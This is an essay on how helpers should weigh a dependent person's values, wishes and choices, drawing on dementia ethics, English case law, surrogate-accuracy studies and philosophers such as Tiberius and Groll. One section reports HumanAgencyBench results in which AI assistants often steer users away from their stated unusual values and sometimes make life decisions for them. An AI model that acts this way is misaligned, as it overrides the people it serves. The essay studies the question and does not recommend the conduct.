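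Seana Shiffrin has a less demanding view of autonomy. She thinks part of its point is to let people control their own experience by making choices, and Margo can still choose even if she has no values left. If Margo wants the antibiotics, her helper would then have reason to provide them out of respect as well as care. Dworkin's defenders can accept that such choices matter but deny that they have the same authority as decisions based on a person's convictions.

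### How English law handles the conflict

In England and Wales, Margo's helper would first have to find out whether her directive is legally binding. A competent adult can refuse treatment in advance. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be in writing, signed and witnessed, and must specifically state that it applies to such treatment. A valid refusal that covers the situation binds the doctors, whatever they think is best for her. But it stops being valid if she has since done something "clearly inconsistent" with its remaining her fixed decision. The statute doesn't specify whether she must have had capacity when she did it, so lawyers can disagree about whether Margo's request for antibiotics would count.

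If no valid refusal applies, Margo's helper has to decide by her best interests under section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers her past and present wishes and her values. The government's explanatory notes to the Act say that the test is objective and that no factor automatically has priority. They say past wishes may be particularly important alongside current ones in cases such as progressive dementia, and that well-considered written statements are likely to carry particular weight. So Margo's directive would count for a good deal even if it weren't binding, but so would her present contentment, and the Act has no formula for weighing them.

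The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013). David James had been on a ventilator in critical care for months and had suffered a stroke and repeated infections. He could no longer make medical decisions, but he seemed to recognise his family and friends and enjoy their visits. The hospital asked permission to withhold treatments such as resuscitation if he got worse. His family believed he still took pleasure in life and would want it to continue.

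The trial judge refused the hospital's request. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision, partly because it thought that the patient's wishes should be judged by what a reasonable patient would think. Mr James died ten days later. The Supreme Court held that the reasonable patient test was wrong, and that the question was what mattered to Mr James as an individual. A treatment wasn't futile if it could return him to a quality of life that he would regard as worthwhile, even if it couldn't cure him. But by the time of the Court of Appeal's decision he had deteriorated so far that the treatments were no longer in his best interests, so the Supreme Court upheld the result.

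The ruling makes it harder for doctors to substitute their own idea of a life worth living for the patient's, but it doesn't settle Margo's case. Lady Hale told decision-makers to ask what the patient's attitude to the treatment "is or would be likely to be". Those two attitudes probably matched for Mr James, but they differ for Margo, because she now wants to live and the woman who signed the directive would have refused treatment.

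But present wishes can be decisive. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B* (2015), a 73-year-old man with a long-standing mental illness refused to let surgeons amputate his badly infected leg, although he was likely to die without the operation. He lacked the capacity to decide, and his refusal was closely linked to religious delusions. Mr Justice Peter Jackson visited him in hospital and ruled that forcing the operation on him would not be in his best interests. The judge treated the man's wishes and beliefs as part of who he was, not just as symptoms to discount. Unlike Margo's helper, though, the judge had no earlier competent decision to weigh against those wishes.

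### "Will and preferences"

Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, requires measures relating to the exercise of legal capacity to respect a person's "rights, will and preferences", and doesn't mention best interests. The committee that monitors the convention said in 2014 that helpers should base decisions on an adult's will and preferences instead of best interests. It added that helpers who can't find these out despite serious efforts should act on the best interpretation of them.

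English courts still apply the best interests test. In December 2025, the Court of Protection considered the case of a 44-year-old man with Down syndrome who needed dialysis three times a week and had missed or cut short many sessions. His father, who cared for him, thought he didn't need it. The court agreed to move the man into supported accommodation and deprive him of his liberty there. The test allows such an order even against a person's wishes, which is why the committee wants countries to abandon it.

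The convention's phrase is a problem for Margo's helper because her will and her preferences may differ. George Szmukler (2019), a psychiatrist who writes about mental health law, proposes that "will" means a person's settled values and commitments, while "preferences" means her present inclinations. When they conflict, he gives priority to the will. This works well for people whose illness comes and goes. During a manic episode, a man with bipolar disorder may want to give away money he has spent years saving for his children. He will care about them again in a month, so a helper who stops him is protecting something the man himself values.

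Szmukler's reading works less well for Margo. It leads back to Dworkin's conclusion if her will is what she settled on before she became ill, and to Jaworska's if her will is whatever she is now most deeply committed to, so the helper still has to decide which counts. The reading also gives little guidance on helping people with profound lifelong disabilities, who may never have expressed settled values. And it gives the wrong answer when a harmful attitude has lasted long enough to look settled, as the wish to be thin can in anorexia.

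A more general objection is that the distinction again lets someone else judge that a person's present preference doesn't express her real will, and then override it, which is what the committee wanted to end. Szmukler can answer that a helper who can't satisfy both her will and her present preference has to choose between them anyway, and that it is better to choose by her values than by a doctor's idea of her good. This answer is good when there is clear evidence of her values, but it also gives a confident helper a respectable way to ignore what she is telling him.

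### Giving present preferences a say

When doctors in the United States try substituted judgment first and best interests second, they may never consult a patient who lacks the capacity to decide. Navin and Wasserman (2018), in *Capacity for Preferences*, argue that the patient's own preferences should also guide decisions, even when a surrogate is available.

This proposal is modest because guidance needn't be decisive. It should make the most difference to everyday care. Margo may not understand what pneumonia is, but she can prefer syrup to tablets, her own room to a hospital ward, and one nurse to another. Her directive doesn't cover any of this, and her earlier values probably don't either. Ignoring these preferences would distress her and gain nothing. If she fights off every injection, her resistance also counts against a treatment that would require staff to repeatedly hold her down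 over a week.

Her past values may still matter in small choices. Suppose Margo was a vegetarian for forty years, and one lunchtime she asks for the sausages on her neighbour's plate. Her helper should refuse if her critical interests always come first, and pass her the sausages if only her present enjoyment counts. He could also tell her they are meat and see what she does. If she pushes the plate away, she still has the value and had only failed to recognise the food. If she says "lovely" and starts eating, the value no longer guides her, at least today. He might still hesitate, because she gave up meat for the animals' sake, not her own, and their interests haven't changed.

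## Finding out what another person values

Rosa's brother believes she values being an attentive mother. He has watched her for eight years, but he also thinks mothers ought to be attentive, so he may have noticed the school concerts more than the evenings when she was glad to get away.

Mistakes like this wouldn't show that values are the wrong target. A doctor with a faulty blood pressure gauge should still want the patient's blood pressure to be normal. But a helper who aims at someone's values and keeps misreading them may serve those values worse than a helper who does what the person asks.

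### How often relatives guess right

Most of the evidence comes from medicine. Researchers can't ask unconscious patients what they want, so they ask people who are well enough to answer. The patient says, for example, whether she would want doctors to revive her if she were in a coma after a stroke, and a relative or chosen proxy separately predicts her answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of people and 151 imagined situations. The proxies were right 68 per cent of the time. Proxies whom the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't make the predictions more accurate.

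Percentages like this can make proxies look better than they are. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 96 per cent of proxies correctly predicted whether someone would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. But only five of the 200 patients would have refused it, and only one of their five proxies predicted the refusal. Since 97.5 per cent of patients and the same share of proxies said yes, pairs matched at random would have agreed about 95.1 per cent of the time. The real proxies beat that by 0.9 percentage points out of a possible 4.9. This ratio, called kappa, is 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In another of the study's four scenarios, kappa was slightly below zero.

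Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, compared proxies' predictions with those of a rule based on what Americans in general say they want, which uses no information about the patient's character or past. The rule predicts that people want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and don't want it otherwise. In the scenarios where the researchers could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the proxies 78.4 per cent. Knowing the patient gave the proxies no overall advantage, though the researchers suspect that these scenarios were easier than most.

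All of this concerns treatment choices, but a daughter may know what her father cares about without knowing what he would say about dialysis. *A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* claims that it is "fairly easy" to infer people's values from what they do over time, because values are much of what makes their actions coherent. If so, one might expect information about a patient's values to help proxies more than information about treatment choices, which cover only the situations the patient thought of.

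*Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto and colleagues, 2001) reports a randomised trial of 401 outpatients aged 65 or over, each with a proxy they had chosen, usually a husband, wife or child. The proxies predicted whether the patient would want each of four life-sustaining treatments in nine different illnesses. One group did this without any directive. Two groups first read a form on which the patient had recorded treatment choices for various illnesses, and two read a form about the activities the patient valued in life. In one group of each pair, the patient and proxy also discussed the form.

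None of the four groups that read a form predicted significantly better than the group without one, for any illness or treatment. But among pairs in which the patient had never written a directive, talking made people more comfortable and more convinced that the proxy understood.

The trial is as much evidence against written treatment choices as against written values. It also can't show whether the proxies misread the values. A husband might learn from the form that his wife's garden matters most to her without knowing whether she would accept a month on a ventilator for a small chance of getting back to it. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* covered more than single treatment choices. People ranked statements about the end of life, and their relatives predicted the rankings poorly.

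The evidence on whether discussing a patient's preferences makes proxies more accurate is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which proxies who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate, though pairs who have such discussions may also know each other better in other ways. According to *I Wish I Knew*, discussion seems mainly to make proxies less likely to say that they don't know what the patient wants. That is bad if their answers are no more often right, because a proxy who admits to not knowing might ask someone else.

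### Reading one's own wishes into someone else

One source of error is projection, which means assuming that someone else shares one's own values or wishes. Angela Fagerlin and colleagues (2001) asked proxies what they would want for themselves and what they thought the other person would want. Some proxies were students predicting for a parent, and others had been chosen by older patients. Their predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the other person's. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, found something similar among 153 people in relationships, who expected their partners to decide much as they would themselves.

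Projection is sometimes reasonable. Suppose 70 per cent of people would refuse a certain treatment. A proxy who knows nothing about a stranger, and assumes the stranger is like her, will be right 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If she always guessed "refuse", she would be right 70 per cent of the time. But if husbands and wives tend to think alike, projecting onto a spouse may be more accurate than either. Fagerlin and colleagues found that proxies who projected were right more often than those who predicted the opposite of their own wishes. However, the errors affect people who differ from their helpers, and they are the people who most need a helper who knows them.

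A proxy can also know what someone cares about and still choose differently because the two of them feel differently about risk. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people thought they should respect their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely set aside their own. It suggests that some of their errors may come from different attitudes to risk rather than from misunderstanding what their partner wanted. Rosa and her brother might agree completely about how much her daughter matters, but he may be happy to sign a lease that would keep Rosa awake at night because she could only just afford it.

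### Whose true self?

The problem may be worse for values than for treatment choices, because observers' moral views affect what they take another person to be like deep down. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe (2014) showed this in *Value Judgments and the True Self*. People who read about a change in someone's behaviour were more likely to say the new behaviour reflected that person's true self if they thought the change was morally good. Where liberals and conservatives disagreed about which behaviour was good, they also tended to disagree about which was true to the person.

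One of the experiments described a man called Mark, who is torn about homosexuality. In one version, he believes it is wrong but is attracted to men. In the other, he believes it is acceptable but has negative feelings about same-sex couples. People's views about which side was Mark's true self depended on their own morals. Liberals were more inclined than conservatives to choose the side that accepted homosexuality, whether that was a feeling or a belief. If people simply thought that our feelings are truer to us than our beliefs, or the reverse, they would have chosen Mark's feelings in both versions or his beliefs in both.

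Everyone who read a given version had the same information about Mark, so the disagreement must come from the readers. They were judging a stranger from a short description, and someone who has known Mark for twenty years might do better. But a helper who has known someone that long also has more evidence to pick from, so a brother who wants to see Rosa as a devoted mother can find hundreds of examples.

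A person's own morals are more likely to distort their judgment of what someone else values than their understanding of what she says she wants. If Rosa says that she doesn't want visitors today, her brother may think that's a pity, but his morals don't change what he heard. To say what she values, he has to decide which of her conflicting attitudes she really identifies with. If he decides by asking which one is better, he will keep concluding that, deep down, she agrees with him. He will also feel that he is respecting her, because he won't realize that he is overruling her.

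Wishes need interpreting too. John Lantos, a doctor and bioethicist, told American Medical News (2009) that there is always a question of "what exactly the person meant" and whether the patient's current situation calls for a change of plan. According to *Hope for the Future*, traditional directives typically cover only a few situations, such as when a patient will soon die whatever doctors do. Margo's helper has to decide whether she counted a week of antibiotics as "life-saving treatment". To do that, he needs to know why she signed the directive, which again means guessing at her values.

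That is a good reply to anyone who thinks a helper can avoid the problem by sticking to the person's words. But words usually leave less room for interpretation than values do. A directive that refuses resuscitation may be unclear about a feeding tube, but nobody could honestly read it as a request to be resuscitated. "Her family meant everything to her" is compatible both with fighting for every extra week with them and with refusing treatment to spare them.

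A helper can check his view of what a person values against what she says. If the brother has to explain away most of Rosa's requests to defend his account of her values, he is probably describing his own. He could also show the evidence to a friend of hers who disagrees with him about how mothers should live, and see whether the friend draws the same conclusion.

### Deciding without being sure

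Sulmasy and Snyder recommend substituted interests, one of several standards proposed for proxies who can't tell what the patient would have chosen. Sulmasy says in Medical Ethics Advisor's *Surrogate model focuses on substituted interests* that doctors too often start by asking what the patient would have wanted, which nobody can know very well. He would have them first ask the family what kind of person the patient is and what her values are, which relatives are supposed to know best. The doctor and the family then work out together what would be best for someone like that in her medical situation. If she left a directive, they use it as a guide, and she should state in it how strictly she wants them to follow it.

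In Sulmasy and Snyder's model, the doctor makes a recommendation instead of leaving the family to decide alone. Sulmasy says families feel abandoned when a doctor hands them the whole decision, and that qualitative studies suggest they find a recommendation helpful. He and Snyder recognise that their model might bring back medical paternalism. The experiments on the true self make that worry more serious, because a doctor with firm views about a good death may hear them confirmed in whatever the family says. The model also assumes that families are experts on the patient's values, which is plausible but needs more support than the studies of proxies provide. Sulmasy and Snyder say researchers would need to study whether the model serves patients' values better.

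John Phillips and David Wendler (2015) propose the endorsed life approach, in which a proxy chooses whatever does most to further the kind of life the patient wanted to lead, including any effect the patient hoped to have on other people. The proxy doesn't have to imagine how the patient would have made a particular decision. If a man organised his life around not being a burden to his children, his proxy can act on that without guessing what he would have said about a ventilator if he had been frightened or in pain. *A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* objects that people endorse several things at once, and that the approach gives no way to choose between them when they conflict.

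*A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* starts from a problem that Linus Broström and colleagues found with asking what the patient would have decided. The answer depends on when we imagine her deciding. We could imagine her just before she lost the ability, when she may already have been confused, or years earlier, when her mind was sharpest. We could also imagine her deciding as she typically did, even if she was mildly depressed for most of her life. These can give different answers, and there seems to be no good reason to pick one over the others.

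The paper gives the example of Phil, a retired philosopher who lived for his family and for intellectual inquiry. Late in life he became so anxious that he put off even small decisions. A stroke has now left him permanently unconscious and on a respirator. The younger Phil would probably have wanted it switched off, but the anxious Phil might never have been able to face the decision. The paper proposes that his daughter ask herself, "what would I decide if the patient's values were my own?" She applies her own judgment to her father's values, concludes that he can no longer have either of the things he lived for, and has the respirator switched off.

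The mixed judgment standard makes it explicit that somebody other than Phil has to do the weighing, which the other standards leave vague. But it makes part of the decision depend on who the proxy is. Suppose Phil has two daughters who agree entirely about his values, but one is much more willing to gamble on a small chance of recovery. In a less hopeless case, they could both follow the standard correctly and reach opposite decisions. *Toward a Psychology of Surrogate Decision Making* asks whether people deciding for others predict what the others want or just apply their own way of deciding in an incomplete or distorted form. Under the mixed judgment standard, they are supposed to use their own way of deciding, but with the other person's values.

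A proxy can reduce this problem without giving up the standard. If Phil never took financial risks and always booked the earlier train, his daughter knows something about how he made decisions and can use it. Rosa's brother can ask which flat he would choose if he cared about Rosa's daughter as much as Rosa does, and then whether Rosa would feel safe paying the rent.

### Predicting a patient's choice by computer

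To improve on the simple rule that did as well as proxies, Wendler and others want to add facts such as the patient's age, sex and religion. They call the result a patient preference predictor. Wendler told the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck that doctors might tell a family that the tool predicts the patient wouldn't want dialysis, and that they will follow this prediction unless the family has reason to think otherwise. Relatives who knew the patient's wishes could still speak up, and the others wouldn't have to feel that the death was their decision.

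Some people find it disrespectful to decide for a patient based on what others of her age and religion want. Brian Earp and colleagues (2024) try to meet this objection with a personalised version, which would use a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) trained on material about the patient herself. This could include her medical records, conversations with her doctors and perhaps her social media posts, if she or her proxy had agreed. When Earp spoke to Kusterbeck, the tool was "still mostly theoretical" and his team was working on a prototype to test.

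The tool would be hard to test. Researchers can compare its predictions with what patients say about imagined illnesses, but seriously ill people often change their answers. It would also predict a patient's choice rather than the values behind it. Suppose a woman has told several doctors that she would refuse a ventilator because she wrongly believes that nobody ever comes off one. A perfectly accurate tool would predict that she would refuse, and a proxy who knew only the prediction could not discover her mistake. The tool would be more useful if it also showed him the remarks on which it based its prediction.

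In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 people who had already made decisions for a patient, and 21 of them liked the idea of a tool that predicts a patient's preferences. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had decided based on the patient's best interests, not on what the patient would have chosen. Many interviewees thought the proxy, not the patient's preferences, should determine how to decide. Some also feared that hospitals would use the tool to deny expensive care, or that it would be biased against minorities.

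### Asking what people pay attention to

Finding out what someone values is easier while she can still talk, but "What do you value?" is a poor question, because most people answer "family" or "honesty". *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) suggests asking people about choices they have made. It defines values as criteria people use in choosing that aren't merely instrumental. For example, someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may want one that is open and quiet enough for a proper talk. She needs it to be open for practical reasons, but she wants a proper talk because of what she cares about in friendship.

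One chatbot built for this purpose asks people about meaningful choices and what they paid attention to when making them. It keeps asking until it can write a "values card", which has a title, a short summary and a list of the things the person looks out for. Two people who both say "honesty" may get quite different cards, because one looks for weak points in her evidence and the other looks for ways a listener might misunderstand her.

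Rosa's brother could learn much more from a card like this than from the phrase "attentive mother". Perhaps Rosa looks out for the moment on the walk home when her daughter starts to talk about her day. Then a flat round the corner from the school might be worse than one fifteen minutes away on foot. If she cares about bedtime instead, the distance may hardly matter, as long as she doesn't have to work evenings.

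Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three deliberately divisive questions. One was how a chatbot should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. Participants also judged which of two values was wiser in a given situation, and the researchers combined these judgments into a "moral graph". Of the participants, 89.1 per cent felt well represented by the process, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest.

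These figures show that people liked the process, but not that the cards were accurate. People may recognise themselves in any well-written, flattering description, as they do in horoscopes. Participants also said they came away with a better idea of what mattered to them. The interview may have uncovered what they already valued, or it may have helped them make up their minds. A card that records a view someone formed during the interview isn't much use to a proxy five years later. The researchers were trying to guide AI systems that serve many people, so they had no need to test whether a relative could use one person's card to decide for her. It would be easy to repeat Ditto's trial with these cards instead of his forms.

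### Accepting an unusual value

A helper who has been told what someone values may still not accept it. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) includes a set of 500 tests of how AI assistants respond in this situation. In each, an invented user states a very unusual value and must choose between serving it and getting something most people want, such as money. Suppose a man cares a great deal about palindromes, words that read the same backwards, and is thinking of taking a worse-paid job because the company's name is one. The assistant scores well if it accepts the value and helps him act on it, and badly if it steers him towards the money.

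The 25 models tested scored 42 per cent on average. Meta's models did best, with 56 per cent, followed by xAI's with 52, while Anthropic's came last with 25. But Anthropic's models did best overall across the six kinds of behaviour the researchers measured. Another of the six was whether an assistant leaves important life decisions to the user, even when the user asks it to decide. Anthropic's models scored 60 per cent on this and xAI's only 18. An assistant can therefore be good at going along with what someone values and still be too ready to make important life decisions for them.

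All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the assistants people use now. Language models also wrote the tests and graded the answers. To check the grading, the researchers had 468 people assess 900 answers across the six behaviours. The grader's scores matched the average human score moderately well, and more closely than individual people's scores matched one another. People evidently disagree a good deal about what it means to support someone's control over their own life.

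A low score for steering may not always be a fault, either. A good friend of the palindrome lover would probably mention the salary and ask whether he has thought about the rent, just as a friend of the grass-counter would ask whether he misses playing the piano. The friend would overstep only if he kept pressing after a clear answer. Sturgeon and colleagues tested only single replies, so they couldn't see whether an assistant would drop the subject after raising the money once.

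## When a helper may go against the person's values

A friend who mentions the palindrome lover's salary once and then drops the subject hasn't really gone against his values. People sometimes consider doing much more. *Helping Friends* (Tiberius 2014) describes a friend, Liam, who is marrying a controlling man who doesn't appreciate him and seems to everyone else to be making him miserable.

The people around Liam can't all help him in the same way. His therapist can probably be blunt, because she knows his situation and has seen how people manage to change. His mother has never really accepted that he is gay, so he would suspect her motives, and she will probably help most by saying nothing. His friends may find a way to talk to him about what the relationship is doing to other things he cares about. All of them may be right about the fiancé and about what is good for Liam, but that doesn't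 determine what any of them should do.

### Four conditions

In *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, Tiberius says it can make sense to discount, ignore or override someone's values for that person's own good under four conditions:

1. The values are truly harmful to the person.
2. The person could change.
3. The helper has the right kind of relationship with the person. This depends on trust, on how well he knows her, on how skilfully he can raise a sensitive subject, and on how much their lives overlap.
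4. The helper is well placed to judge all of this.

She offers no formula for combining them. Former spouses may know each other better than anyone else does, but neither assumes any longer that the other wants what is best for them. A woman's parents may care about her welfare more than anything and still see her as the child she used to be. Someone she trusts and who knows her well can put things so badly that she stops listening. A therapist can manage with less intimate knowledge of a client because therapists know more about people in general. And a husband can criticise his wife's values more freely than most friends could, because he has to live with the results.

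Trust matters here mostly because help doesn't work without it. People find it hard to change their values, and they won't make the effort unless they expect the change to do them good. Advice from someone with a possible ulterior motive gives them little reason to expect that.

The requirement that the person could change makes more sense for persuasion than for emergencies. Tiberius mentions people who have fallen into cults. If a cult member is about to drink poison on his leader's orders, a friend who knocks the cup out of his hand can save his life even if he never gives up his beliefs. But if the cult member would just pour himself another cup, the friend has only delayed his death by a few minutes.

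### Why force needs more than advice

A helper who opposes someone's values can leave her worse off even if he is right about them. A friend may hurt her and damage the friendship. People also stop confiding in friends who criticise their choices too often, so he may not hear from her when a bad romance ends. A professional may make her feel disrespected and trust other professionals less, and he may be breaking the rules of his job. Tiberius concludes that helpers shouldn't usually ignore a person's actual values just because other values would suit her better.

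Helpers can give advice, offer alternatives, withdraw their support, intervene directly, or use coercion or force. Tiberius holds that her conditions become stricter as the means become more intrusive. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that calling off the wedding would benefit Liam by 50 units if his friends are right about his fiancé. A frank talk would do him 2 units of harm in hurt feelings whether or not it works, so it is worth trying if there is more than a 4 per cent chance that they are right and he will listen. Boycotting the wedding would do him 15 units of harm, so it needs more than a 30 per cent chance of doing good. Locking him in his flat that morning would do him 40 units of harm, so it needs more than an 80 per cent chance. The threshold for locking him in is even higher, because if his friends are wrong they may also wreck a good marriage.

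According to the Notre Dame review of Tiberius's book, *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment*, the difficulties she describes for friends aren't unique to her theory. This seems right, since a friend who only wanted Liam to get more of what he desires would meet the same suspicion and cause the same hurt. The conditions are useful whatever a helper aims at, so they don't support aiming at values in particular.

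### Joe and the woman who stays

Joe is a gay evangelical Christian. He deeply values his faith and his church, but the church completely rejects his sexuality. If he also values having satisfying romantic relationships, his values conflict badly. Tiberius says that, given her own beliefs about religions like his, she would probably try to talk him into joining a different church. But she isn't sure this would help. Joe may be unable to stop believing that living as a gay man would lead to eternal damnation. He may not care that much about romance. He may also take the suggestion as proof that she doesn't understand his religion, and he would lose one of the few people he can talk to about the problem.

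By her own conditions, a friend who doesn't share Joe's faith has a weak case for pressing him to leave his church. She can't easily tell how much harm the church does him, or whether he could change. Her views about religion will also probably affect what she thinks he wants deep down, as in the experiments on the true self. She could do something less intrusive, such as introducing him to gay Christians who stayed in churches like his and to others who left. Another gay member of his church could reasonably say a lot more.

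The case for intervening is much stronger when a woman is putting herself and her children at risk by staying with an abusive partner. Tiberius thinks that, if she values the relationship, she almost certainly needs to adjust her values, because the relationship conflicts with things that matter more to her, or that ought to matter more if she is to fulfil her values over time. Friendship may even require trying to intervene. If she already cares more about her children's safety than about her partner, a friend can appeal to what she already values. If she doesn't, the friend has to rely on his own forecast of how her life will go.

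Tiberius also points out that the woman may not value the relationship. She may stay because she has no money, or because she fears what her partner will do if she leaves. Trying to change her values would then insult her without making her safer, and she would be better off with a spare room and help planning a safe way out. If she does value the relationship, her friend can tell her plainly what he has seen, and he should stay in touch whatever she decides, because an ultimatum could leave her with nobody except her partner.

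He may also have to report, against her wishes, that the children are in danger. He would be doing this for the children, so he needn't show that it will be good for her.

### When the decision belongs to the person

Tiberius's conditions mostly concern whether opposing someone would do her good. They also protect her values but not her choices, which can go against those values. Suppose Rosa's brother has told her about the bus journey, and on a good day she tells him to rent the cheap flat anyway. Suppose he is also right that she would be better off near the school. If only her well-being matters, he should weigh the benefit of the expensive flat against how upset she would be if he overruled her, and he might end up renting the expensive one.

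Groll (*Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, 2012) would say that a helper should not weigh the benefit of acting against the person's refusal. In his main example, a man who has had a stroke needs a feeding tube to survive. He understands that the operation would help him a great deal at minimal risk, but he refuses because he doesn't think it is worth the risk. His doctor may try to change his mind, but she must not operate.

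Carl needs the same operation. He is confused about where he is and has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor. He has never been able to make medical decisions, so somebody else has to decide. Carl insists he doesn't want surgery. The person deciding might reasonably go along with this, because forcing treatment on a patient who fights it can do more harm than the illness. Groll also thinks it may be good in itself for Carl to shape his own life as far as he can.

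If nobody operates on either man, it is because he refused. But Carl's refusal counts only because following it would be good for him, and whoever decides must weigh it against everything else that affects his good. Groll calls a will that outweighs those other considerations substantially decisive. The stroke patient's refusal is structurally decisive, which means that the doctor must stop treating what is good for him as the question to settle about the operation. Groll imagines a doctor who weighs everything and then tells the patient she has decided against surgery because he doesn't want it. The patient asks, "What do you mean you have decided?" Although the doctor has done what he wants because he wants it, she has still failed to respect him.

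This kind of authority differs from an expert's. An expert's claim gives you no reason to believe it if you know it is false. But a patient's demand gives his doctor a reason to obey even if she knows that obeying will do him no good. So when Rosa gives her brother an instruction, he shouldn't treat it as one more piece of evidence about what is good for her, alongside her diary and bank statements.

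On Groll's view, Rosa's brother can argue for the expensive flat, but he must not sign for it if she isn't persuaded. He also can't secretly pay the difference himself. Groll discusses a woman who pays off a friend's debts without his knowledge. She isn't going against his will, since it has never occurred to him that anyone might do this, but she is still managing his good for him without leaving the decision to him. On her bad days Rosa is more like Carl, except that her brother must still respect anything she decided on a good day. If she hasn't decided anything about cigarettes, her request for one matters only to the extent that giving it to her would be good for her.

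Groll himself doubts that authority is the whole explanation. Eleanor bans trans fats from her company's cafeteria for her employees' own good, although they all oppose the ban. Zella brings in the same ban because her employees have asked for it and she agrees that it would be good for them, though she doesn't think she needs their permission. Only Eleanor seems to be acting wrongly. But neither owner treats her employees' will as structurally decisive, and if one group of employees has authority over such matters, so does the other. Groll suggests that the difference lies in Eleanor's attitude. She overrules her employees partly because she thinks they are able to judge soundly but are failing to do so.

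That fits both cases, but Groll calls it a hard question why Rosa's ability to make a good choice should stop her brother from intervening when she really is about to make a bad one. He leaves the question open because answering it would require an account of what is valuable about autonomy. *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights* also argues that Groll has misidentified the right that paternalism infringes. Neither problem means that the doctor may operate, and most people are probably surer that she mustn't than of any theory about why.

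Grill also raises a more practical difficulty. Rosa's brother has to know what she has decided. If Rosa sighs and says she supposes it had better be the cheap one, she may be giving him an instruction or hoping he will talk her out of it.

### Sharing the person's ends

The doctor owes her patient this respect even if she dislikes him. In *Against Beneficence* (2008), Kyla Ebels-Duggan makes a related argument about people who love each other. She argues that loving someone means sharing their ends, the things they have set out to do or bring about, rather than aiming at their well-being. Stern and Watts, in *Love's Object, Love's Aim*, list her among the philosophers who separate love from care. Ebels-Duggan draws on Kant, who held that loving other people requires us to make their ends our own, as long as those ends aren't immoral.

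The argument is that an adult decides for herself what is worth pursuing. A friend who takes charge of her well-being, even kindly, treats her rather like a small child. If he shares her ends instead, her taking up a project gives him a reason to help, and he doesn't first have to work out whether it is good for her. A friend could then help Dahlia sell her house because her campaign now matters to him too, without pretending that she will be better off.

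Sharing Rosa's ends would change what her brother does when she is asleep one afternoon and her daughter needs someone to hear her lines for the school play. If he aims only at Rosa's well-being, he has little reason to help the girl, because hearing the lines himself doesn't make Rosa an attentive mother. If he shares Rosa's end, he wants her daughter to get some attention, so he hears the lines. He would also stop planning Rosa's good hour for her and ask what she would like to do with it.

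But Rosa depends on her brother. Rivera (2011) argues that a helper who focuses on satisfying a dependent person's chosen ends can miss the harm he may do to her ability to choose freely according to her own values and to use her own resources later. Rosa's brother might carry out her plans so efficiently that after three months she no longer feels able to run her own diary. She might also start choosing ends she thinks are less trouble for him, and the cheap flat could be one of them. He would then be sharing an end that she adopted only because he was helping her.

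This is a strong objection to the view that a helper should only share the person's ends. Ebels-Duggan could answer that Rosa's ends include staying in charge of her own life, and they probably do. But a helper may need to protect a person's ability to run their own life even when the person has stopped caring about it. If Rosa tells her brother one day to deal with everything, he has a good reason to hand her the diary and ask her to choose one thing.

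### Food and monuments

If Rosa's brother shared all her ends, he could soon run out of money. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, gives a reason for not paying for everything she wants. He describes a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man wants the monument more than the food, but it doesn't follow that he has as strong a claim to other people's help with the monument as he would have to their help with getting enough to eat. Thomas Nagel later argued similarly that anyone has a reason to want a stranger's bad headache to stop, but most people have little reason to care whether he climbs Kilimanjaro, even if he would happily put up with the headache to reach the top.

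Scanlon takes such cases to show that we judge the urgency of people's claims by an objective standard, one not based solely on the preferences of the people affected. Porter (2024) summarises the view in *Enacted appreciation and the meta-normative structure of urgency*, writing that an interest is urgent insofar as its effect on our well-being changes what support others owe us.

On this view, the importance the man attaches to the monument doesn't determine how much help he can claim. The view is about what people owe one another, so it doesn't show that he would be better off with the food. It also doesn't show that anyone may stop him from spending his own money on stone, and a friend may still choose to help him build.

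Urgency therefore matters little while Rosa's brother is spending her money, but it matters a lot if her money runs out and he has to use his own. Suppose Rosa needs medicine, and the flat near the school costs £300 a month more than the cheap one. Suppose she has also come to value keeping bees as much as being a mother. On Scanlon's view, she has a strong claim to help with the medicine. She may have some claim to help with the flat, since most people would think it urgent for an eight-year-old to see her mother. She has hardly any claim to help with buying a beehive, even if she would go without the medicine to get one.

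Scanlon admits that the reasons for using an objective standard "seem inconclusive and possibly circular". The reasoning would be circular if food is urgent because people have a strong claim to it, since its urgency then can't explain why the claim is strong. If food is urgent because nearly everyone wants it, the standard rests on preferences after all, and the preferences of the man's neighbours override his. He could fairly ask why their view of what matters should decide what help he gets. They could reply that people who disagree about gods still need some way to share out help, but that is a reason to have a common standard and doesn't show which one is right.

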